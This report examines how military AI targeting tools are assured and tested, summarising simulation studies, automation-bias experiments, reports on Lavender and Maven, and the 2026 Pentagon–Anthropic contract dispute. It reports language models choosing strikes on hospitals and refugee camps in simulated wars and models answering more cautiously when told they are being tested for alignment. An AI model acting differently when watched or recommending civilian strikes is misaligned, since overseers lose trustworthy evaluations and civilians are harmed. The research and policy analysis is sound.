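An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. In the framework that Kapusta and colleagues propose, the main claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The team breaks this down into smaller claims that it can support with evidence. For the video tool, part of the case might look like this:

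| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finds military lorries in this district by day | Tests on labelled footage of similar terrain | The enemy starts using civilian lorries |
| Analysts reject most false flags within thirty seconds | Exercises with planted errors | A staff shortage leaves them ten seconds |
| The enemy cannot easily fool the tool | Red-team trials with decoys and altered images | A camouflage pattern that the red team did not try |
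| Staff will notice if performance falls | A trial of the monitoring plan | Nobody finds out what the flagged vehicles were |

The work has three phases. While *preparing for assurance*, the team writes down the claims, the evidence each one needs, and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it. To *establish assurance*, the team tests the system, fixes problems and tests it again until the reviewers accept the main claim. It then has to *maintain assurance* by monitoring the system and reassessing it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a risk the team had not anticipated.

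Agreeing on the evidence in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test. The format also helps a reviewer see where the argument is weak. In the example, a large test set for the first claim does not support the second.

Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the required performance, the acceptable risk and the choice of test methods to each programme. They describe the steps only at a high level and acknowledge that programmes need more detail to use them. A well-organised assurance case can still rely on footage from a different continent from the one where the system will be used.

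### Language models in simulated conflicts

A language model that drafts strike plans is harder to test than a vehicle classifier because there is often no single right answer to compare its output with. Researchers have instead run models in simulated conflicts and counted the actions the models selected.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations by October 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional nations in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every nation could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The crisis was the same every time except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each model had ten runs per region.

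The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a bridge and a power station. Drinkall gave each of these ten strikes a casualty value, averaged from three real attacks in a database of armed conflicts. The value was 5 for the bridge and 210 for the hospital.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
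| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

A simulation contained up to 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of them. That rate is still alarming when the target is a hospital. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes, but GPT-4o could not be reliably distinguished from either. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes. Gemini 2.5 made 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East scenario than in the South China Sea scenario, although the military facts were identical.

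The rise in casualty values over time matters for planning tools because a planner would normally revise a plan over many exchanges with the model. A test that stopped after one answer would miss the rise. However, half the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison group.

Newer models do better on a different test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had nine models draft a course of action for each. Three military lawyers turned the legal rules into checklists. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations respected:

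| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open-weight models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |

The small models matter because a unit in the field may have no link to a data centre. Engineers often compress such models by storing their internal numbers less precisely. At the strongest compression that Li and colleagues tried, compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent, so a legal review of the full model would be of little use for the compressed one.

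Most violations occurred because a model had not mentioned the relevant constraint. Having models reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that support it. Conflicting intelligence reduced the tactical quality of the plans more than missing intelligence did. Claude Opus 4.6's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the facts were contradictory, but only to 0.74 when the same share was missing. When reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other.

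Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgment. The three leading commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused the scenarios set in the former Soviet Union, even though they involved similar violence.

Small gaps between the leading models in WARBENCH deserve little weight. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges, and all three were also among the models being tested. On 27 scenarios that human experts had judged, each model agreed with the experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote should reduce the errors, but they could still easily account for the 3.5-point gap between first and second place. The collapse of the small models is far too large to be the result of judging errors.

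### What a simulation can show about lawfulness

A model can answer questions about the rules correctly and still recommend breaking them. GPT-4o tied for the highest score on the 519 multiple-choice questions in *ARMOR 2025*, at 95.4 per cent, but it chose a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The ARMOR questions are also easier than a targeting decision, with three possible answers each, and some have nothing to do with the use of force, such as one about an ethics official's duty to answer a query about a general's financial disclosure.

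A model may also behave differently when a prompt reveals that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 versions of the facts, each ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it. Across 12,800 answers, adding the sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

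The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the answers. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties did in 12 models when it was added. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin studied the decision to go to war, which is legally separate from the choice of whom to attack once war has begun, but the warning still applies to targeting tests. Testers should compare prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary work, because a headquarters will send the second kind.

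Simulations are most useful for ruling out unsuitable models. If a model recommends bombing a hospital that the scenario describes as purely civilian, a force has good reason to reject the model or restrict its use. Avoiding the hospital is much weaker evidence that a model is suitable, because the scenario states what the building is, whereas a commander would have to establish that from uncertain evidence.

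Drinkall classes a railway station as dual-use and a commercial airport as civilian in every run, but the legal status of both depends on how people are using them at the time. Drinkall also assigns no casualty value to military targets, so a strike on a weapons factory surrounded by flats adds nothing to the measured harm, even though an officer would have to judge whether such an attack was proportionate. WARBENCH includes proportionality in its checklists, but somebody had to decide in advance what would count as excessive.

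### Whether people catch the errors

Many safeguards described earlier rely on a person rejecting the software's mistakes. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias*, and unwarranted rejection of its advice *algorithm aversion*. The same crew can show both, accepting a false detection and then ignoring a correct one after the software has caused embarrassment.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the weapons directive, and Lauren Kahn ran an early experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the results. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. They changed their answer 23 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although the experimenters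 had made the advice right or wrong at random.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

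This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The surveys were three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI and had done better in the practice rounds. Statistical controls can only partly correct for those differences. The cadets were also more than a year away from any battlefield, and working through ten aircraft is not much like working through two hundred boxes.

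Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was the more common error, because both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure looks inflated because it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The calculation uses 516 trials, which is close to the total of about 520 easier trials in which cadets should have received AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer.

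Aversion to automated systems can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when its testing was described as unfinished. A trainer would want officers to pay attention to test evidence, but this also means that an outdated test report could mislead good officers in a new theatre. An older review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Improving the video tool could therefore make its remaining errors harder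 to catch.

By contrast, the largest experimental study of serving personnel found no automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting tool for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when collateral damage would be high. More detailed information removed the difference.

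The officers' reluctance to approve AI recommendations is evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to a machine, but it does not show that they can spot the wrong recommendations. An explanation that makes officers more comfortable with good recommendations might also make them more comfortable with bad ones. Participants also knew that researchers were watching and that nobody would die, and Shereshevsky cautions against relying too heavily on a single study.

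Other experiments found much greater reliance on AI advice. In the two studies reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats and then heard random advice from a robot, which reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent. They were less willing to reverse a judgment that somebody was a civilian ally than one that somebody was an enemy. This may offer some protection to civilians whom people have already identified correctly.

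The results probably conflict in part because the studies used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic work, which included all four that did not find it. Soldiers have a stake and usually some expertise, but in a busy operations room they may also have reason to hurry, as the online workers did.

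When the advice appears also matters. Participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before seeing the advice, but the video tool draws its box first, so the analyst never forms an independent view. A force could test whether analysts' rejection rate improves when they classify a sample of vehicles before the box appears. It would also need to test for missed targets and missed civilians when the tool shows no alert, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

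### Reports from recent wars

The most detailed public claims about AI-supported targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. The most serious come from unnamed intelligence officers, whom the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed about Lavender, the system that marks suspected members of armed groups. According to CIGI's *AI at War*, which summarises the investigation, Lavender identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war and marked their homes as potential targets. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent.

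At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. This figure does not measure how many people were wrongly attacked, because the list does not show whom the military struck, what other checks it made or who else was in the house.

The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes the military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. The legal scholar Tal Mimran, quoted by the defence association AFCEA, describes Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, as a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. These accounts explain who has authority but not how carefully commanders used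 it when more recommendations were waiting.

The review time is also disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, automation bias may matter less than the commanders' policy of accepting doubtful identifications, which a careful analyst could do little about.

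The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staff find and process targets. Official and semi-official accounts of it focus on speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues write that United States Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that AI helped American forces strike thousands of targets in a short time.

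Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads that command, wrote on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. This official statement covers policy and speed but includes no error rate, and neither does the comparison of 20 people with 2,000. A smaller team may well be just as accurate, but it has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

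A faster system can make more mistakes in total even if it is more accurate. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If one in ten of the analysts' targets were wrong, they would make ten mistakes a year. An AI system with a tenth of that error rate would make about 182.

Shereshevsky's own concern is attacks on correctly identified targets. The law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. Software eases that limit, so a force could cause far more destruction without breaking the law. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have explored a stricter proportionality rule for AI-assisted strikes, such as presuming a strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed level. They recognise that this could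 encourage an enemy to hide among civilians. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that a state determined to bomb widely might do so without AI.

### Measuring errors in the field

Laboratory tests provide rates that reports from war lack, but they leave out wartime conditions. The West Point figures come from a known number of trials, but those trials had no intelligence reports, commanders or bystanders. Testimony about Lavender describes pressure and shortcuts that no laboratory reproduces, but outsiders cannot tell how typical they were. An analyst cannot simply apply the cadets' 8 per cent to a Gaza target list, because the people, the task and the quality of the advice all differ.

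A force with access to its own records could do much better by drawing a random sample of the tool's recommendations, including those that officers rejected, and having a separate team investigate each one. If the true error rate were about 10 per cent, checking 384 cases would be enough to estimate it to within three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. That is a small number compared with thousands of strikes. Kwik's Iterative Assessment depends on this kind of evidence.

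The investigators would still struggle to establish the truth in some cases. They may be able to tell from a burnt-out lorry whether it carried ammunition, but it is harder to determine whether a dead man belonged to an armed group, particularly if the only evidence is the phone data that put him on the list. Checking the software against its own inputs would mostly repeat the software's mistakes, so the investigators need other evidence for the cases in the sample, such as ground inspections, hospital records or relatives' accounts. Where they cannot get any, they should record the case as unresolved instead of counting it as correct.

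## Contracts, lawful-use clauses and United States policy in 2026

To check a sample of an AI tool's recommendations, investigators need the logs, the exact model version and permission to examine both. If a company supplied the tool, its contract with the buyer largely determines whether investigators get these. The contract also determines who can change the software and what the buyer may do with it. In 2026, the Department of Defense and one of its main AI suppliers went to court after disagreeing about permitted uses.

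### How a contract divides the risk

If the department buys the video tool from a contractor that built it around another company's general-purpose model, the contractor can pass on only the rights that the model developer's licence grants. If that licence does not cover test results or logs, the department may not get them, even if it thought it had bought them.

Test data and audit rights determine what evidence the department gets. A supplier might provide only a single accuracy figure, or it might provide the errors by vehicle type, the origin of the training footage, and a copy of the model for the department's testers to attack. Suppliers have a fair reason to withhold this material, because a rival could learn a lot from it, but a contract can limit access to a few cleared testers. The right to audit has to last as long as the tool is in service, since someone may need to investigate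 a strike years after the purchase.

Federal buyers have been slow to learn from each other about such terms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reports that officials at the Department of Defense and three other agencies said they were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require it. An office negotiating for the video tool's test data might therefore never hear what another office got from the same supplier.

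*Update control* determines who decides when a new version goes into use. Suppose the supplier releases one every four weeks, and the department's testers need three weeks to repeat the farm-lorry tests. If the supplier can install each version on release, analysts spend three weeks out of every four using software that is still being tested. If the department can hold each version until testing is complete, analysts always have a tested version, but it is between three and seven weeks old. A repair for a dangerous fault would also wait three weeks unless the contract provided a faster route.

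A *usage policy* is a supplier's rules on what customers may do with its model. The supplier can write these rules into the contract, train the model to refuse forbidden requests, or monitor customers and cut off those who break the rules. A *lawful-use clause* gives the government permission to use the model for anything the law allows, even if the usage policy forbids it. The clause does not change the model's training. In the WARBENCH tests described earlier, three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, and a lawful-use clause alone would not have made them answer.

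*Liability* terms mostly settle who pays for faulty software, since the state remains responsible for an unlawful strike. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the US Supreme Court set three conditions for shielding a defence contractor from liability under state law for a design defect. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the contractor must have warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. The duty to warn gives a supplier a reason to disclose faults, such as a model's confusion of two kinds of trailer. But a company that designed a general-purpose model to its own specifications may find it harder to claim this protection.

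*Termination* clauses set out how either side can end the contract. An agency can terminate *for convenience* when it no longer wants the work, and it then pays for what the contractor has already done. It can terminate *for default* when the contractor has failed to perform, and the contractor may then owe the extra cost of finding a replacement. A supplier's right to withdraw is more worrying for a force at war, because if the video tool stops working overnight, analysts have to search the footage unaided and may be out of practice.

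### The January strategy

In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritized speed. According to GAO, it called for an "AI first" force, set new timelines for development, and directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. It also required Responsible AI to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That month, Hegseth directed the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

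Responsible AI had previously meant the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, based on its five ethical principles. The addition concerns the supplier's terms, which have little to do with whether a system works. A model with no usage policy would satisfy it even if the model mistook farm lorries for missile launchers. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that Hegseth also directed the CDAO, the department's central AI office, to make existing AI policy consistent with the strategy. The older principles could therefore remain in official policy while the department puts speed first whenever the two conflict.

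The strategy also made model "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI. DefenseScoop reports that the department's contracting office issued guidance to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. A military has good reason to want intelligence summaries without a political slant, but a politically neutral model can still produce inaccurate ones.

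### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, was already a significant military supplier. Much of the department's access to Claude came through Palantir, the contractor that makes the Maven Smart System. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays the appeals court's account of the dispute, in which Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

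Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a product from its own systems and those of its contractors. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The department also ended an Anthropic contract worth an estimated $200 million.

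Most of the department's reasons came from a memorandum by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter the model's weights and guardrails. He also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael thought this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the 3 January operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

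Other companies continued to supply the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI provide models for GenAI.mil, the AI platform that Hegseth announced in December 2025. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department after the government acted against Anthropic and hours before the United States went to war with Iran. The agreement did not include the constraints that Anthropic had sought.

### Two designations and two courts

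The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Definition of risk | Narrower | Broader |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | Three judges upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |
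| Next step | The government can appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin had already granted a preliminary injunction in March, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In August, Lin concluded that the government had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, and that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

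The appeals court applied the broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function to the government. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

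Anthropic argued that it has no back door or remote switch for stopping Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a real difficulty with update control, because a force that freezes its model avoids unwanted changes but has an outdated model within months. Testing each version before installing it would reduce the risk, though testers could miss a refusal that only a rare kind of request triggers. The majority did not require the department to try such measures first, and accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude.

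Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The verbs near "manipulate" in the statute include "sabotage", and Henderson concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association criticised the ruling for making contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company with many civilian customers may find removing them easier than proving that no Claude-based tool is used in its defence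 work.

Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the company's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

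The department has stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven, so the practical effect does not depend on the appeal. Any tool that relied on Claude now needs another model, and its old test results are a poor guide to how that model will behave.

### Whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit

The department has a good argument that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Congress and other elected leaders are accountable for the country's weapons policy in a way that a company's executives are not. Directive 3000.09 allows some lethal autonomous weapons after a senior review, so a supplier that forbids "lethal autonomous warfare" is overriding a public decision. The supplier may also lack the classified facts needed to judge a particular use.

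The department argues on practical grounds that a commander cannot pause an operation to ask a company how it interprets its terms. A force with four suppliers could have four sets of rules, and a planning tool might be available for one part of a mission but not the next. The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilians, and the department has its own lawyers to apply that law.

One argument for further limits is that the law leaves much open. No treaty specifies an acceptable error rate for a targeting tool, and the United States does not require a weapons review for software that only informs a strike. Without such rules, "lawful" may mean only that an officer thought the use was lawful at the time. Surveillance law has a similar gap, since American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. AI makes it practical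 to combine such records for millions of people.

The rules that fill these gaps are often policies, which a government can change much faster than a treaty or a statute. A developer that accepts a lawful-use clause therefore does not know which safeguards will remain months later. The developer may also know better than the buyer where its model fails, and a use that is lawful in principle can still be reckless if the model performs badly at it.

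That last argument supports disclosure more strongly than it supports a supplier's veto. If the developer knows that its model confuses ambulances with military lorries, it can tell the department, whose lawyers can then take the weakness into account. A veto makes more sense where the company objects to the use itself, however well the model performs. In that case the company can decline to sell, as suppliers of other products do, and the government can buy elsewhere. Henderson's concern was that a company that declined could lose much more than the contract.

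Anthropic's limits were also narrow. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said the company did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have violated its limits. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and said it killed 156 people, including 120 children. A usage policy that forbids autonomous weapons does not restrict a model that helps people choose targets, and most of the video tool's risks arise in that work.

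Lawfulness is therefore a necessary limit on use, but it is a poor specification for what the department should buy. Adding Anthropic's two prohibitions would have made the contract stricter without making the model more accurate. Protection against a mistaken strike depends more on contract terms such as test results by vehicle type, notice of known faults, and logs that investigators can read.

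### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, while the litigation was under way. It applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other departments with a national security role. The White House based it on four pillars:

- *Adoption:* agencies remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".
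- *Adaptation:* agencies use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where commercial products do not suit the mission.
- *Assurance:* agencies make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that it operates within the law and government policy, and that testers have evaluated it rigorously.
- *Accountability:* agencies do not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

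The adoption and assurance pillars are in tension because testing takes time and a general-purpose model available to everyone has no single use for testers to examine. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This definition is as demanding as anything in the British directive JSP 936, but the White House did not specify what level of performance is enough.

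The accountability pillar mainly protects Americans. It refers repeatedly to the Constitution, privacy and civil liberties, while the memorandum mentions harm to civilians in war only once, as something AI can help minimise. The memorandum does not name the law of armed conflict, though its general requirement to obey applicable law includes it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center is sceptical even about the domestic protections, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the commitment to constitutional rights as "lip service".

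#### Supplier control over fielded systems

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also forbids anyone from disabling or degrading such a system, or from materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may use contract clauses "or other means" to achieve this.

The rule covers what a supplier can do, regardless of its intent. A model that runs on the supplier's servers would have trouble meeting the rule, because the supplier can switch the servers off. A copy on government servers would meet it more easily if the department installed updates itself. The supplier could still train new versions, but the department would decide when to use them.

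Section 2(c) protects a force from a supplier that changes its mind during a war, but it also prevents the supplier from withdrawing a dangerous version by itself. Suppose the developer discovers that an update makes the video tool mistake ambulances for military lorries. The developer should not be able to disable the update remotely, so it has to reach someone in the government who can. A sensible contract would require the supplier to report serious faults within hours and name an official with authority to stop the tool. The memorandum requires that someone be able to monitor systems and correct problems, but it leaves these arrangements to the agencies.

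#### Ending contracts

Section 3(b) of the memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The provision also covers subcontractors, so a contractor could lose its model supplier halfway through a project. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern. A company that repeatedly delivered unreliable software could qualify, and so could one that refused to give up control over its model.

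Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, such as for a critical mission or a test programme. The agency head must report each exception to the White House within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. These exceptions let an agency keep a supplier that the government would otherwise drop, unlike waivers under National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which let an agency skip a safeguard.

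The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the four pillars into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Suppliers will learn more from those requirements than from the memorandum, especially about what "materially modify" means for a model whose developer changes it every month.

#### Rescission and replacement

Section 3(f) rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance immediately, while section 3(c) gave officials 90 days to issue a replacement policy. The minimum practices for high-impact uses, such as realistic tests and evaluation by outside reviewers, therefore lost their presidential backing before the replacement was due, as did the conditions on using AI to estimate civilian casualties. The law of armed conflict still applied, and the department could still run the same tests under its own policies, but NSM-25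 no longer required them.

The memorandum set several other deadlines:

| Section | Task | Responsible officials | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | Secretary of Defense | 3 September |
| 3(c) | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 3 September |
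| 3(d) | Issue a classified annex | Not specified | 3 September |
| 4(a) | Change procurement so that advanced models from several suppliers reach users quickly | Secretary of Defense and intelligence agencies | 3 October |
| 5(e) | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Secretary of Defense, Director of National Intelligence and director of the National Security Agency | 3 October |
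| 5(f) | Submit standard TEVV methods | Secretary of Defense, through the director of the National Security Agency; Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of an updated Directive 3000.09. In June, Crowell's lawyers had thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war. The 2023 version still governs senior reviews and testing. Programme managers have a difficult choice in the meantime, because a design that meets the current rules may need changes under the next ones. The law requires the Secretary to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, so legislators should hear about a new version even if the department does not publicise it.

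Outsiders may find the TEVV methods harder to follow. Officials must submit them to two White House offices for review, at suitable classification levels, and publish them only "where appropriate". Some secrecy makes sense, since a full test plan could help an enemy find weaknesses. But suppliers need to know which tests their products must pass, and allies may want to know whether American results are good enough for their own reviews.

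The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. The range could help smaller suppliers, few of which can stage a realistic exercise with jammed links and decoy vehicles.

### The civilian purchasing rules and Congress

The replacement governance policy is meant to be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, an April 2025 OMB memorandum on how federal agencies use AI. M-25-21 covers the department's ordinary business software but not AI in national security systems. For high-impact uses, it requires tests before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal decisions that affect them.

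Most of this could apply to the video tool with little change. The military policy would need to replace the appeal, for example with an independent check before the strike or an investigation afterwards. If the civilian text were copied without a replacement, the people affected would lose one of its main protections.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and has the same exception for national security systems, but its contract terms are still a useful example. They stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and they help agencies move their data and models to another supplier. They also give agencies early notice of new AI features and ways to monitor performance. If a contract for Claude had made switching easy, the department could have replaced Claude with less disruption, although testers would still have had to evaluate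 the new model.

The department is also exempt from the public inventory of AI uses that other agencies compile, as GAO notes in its work on generative AI. Outsiders can therefore find out more easily how a civilian agency uses chatbots than how many targeting tools the armed forces have.

Congress has set some requirements that a president cannot rescind. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 became law in December 2025. It requires the department to:

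- set up a team to oversee AI models and write a department-wide framework for assessing them by June 2027
- adopt a policy on AI cybersecurity and develop security requirements for AI suppliers
- exclude and remove AI from certain Chinese companies, including DeepSeek
- create a steering committee on the long-term development of advanced AI

The assessment framework matters most here because it could give programme offices a common standard for test evidence. None of these provisions settles whether a supplier may restrict lawful uses. Congress could settle that by statute, which would be more durable than a company's usage policy or a strategy signed by the Secretary.

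### The October audit

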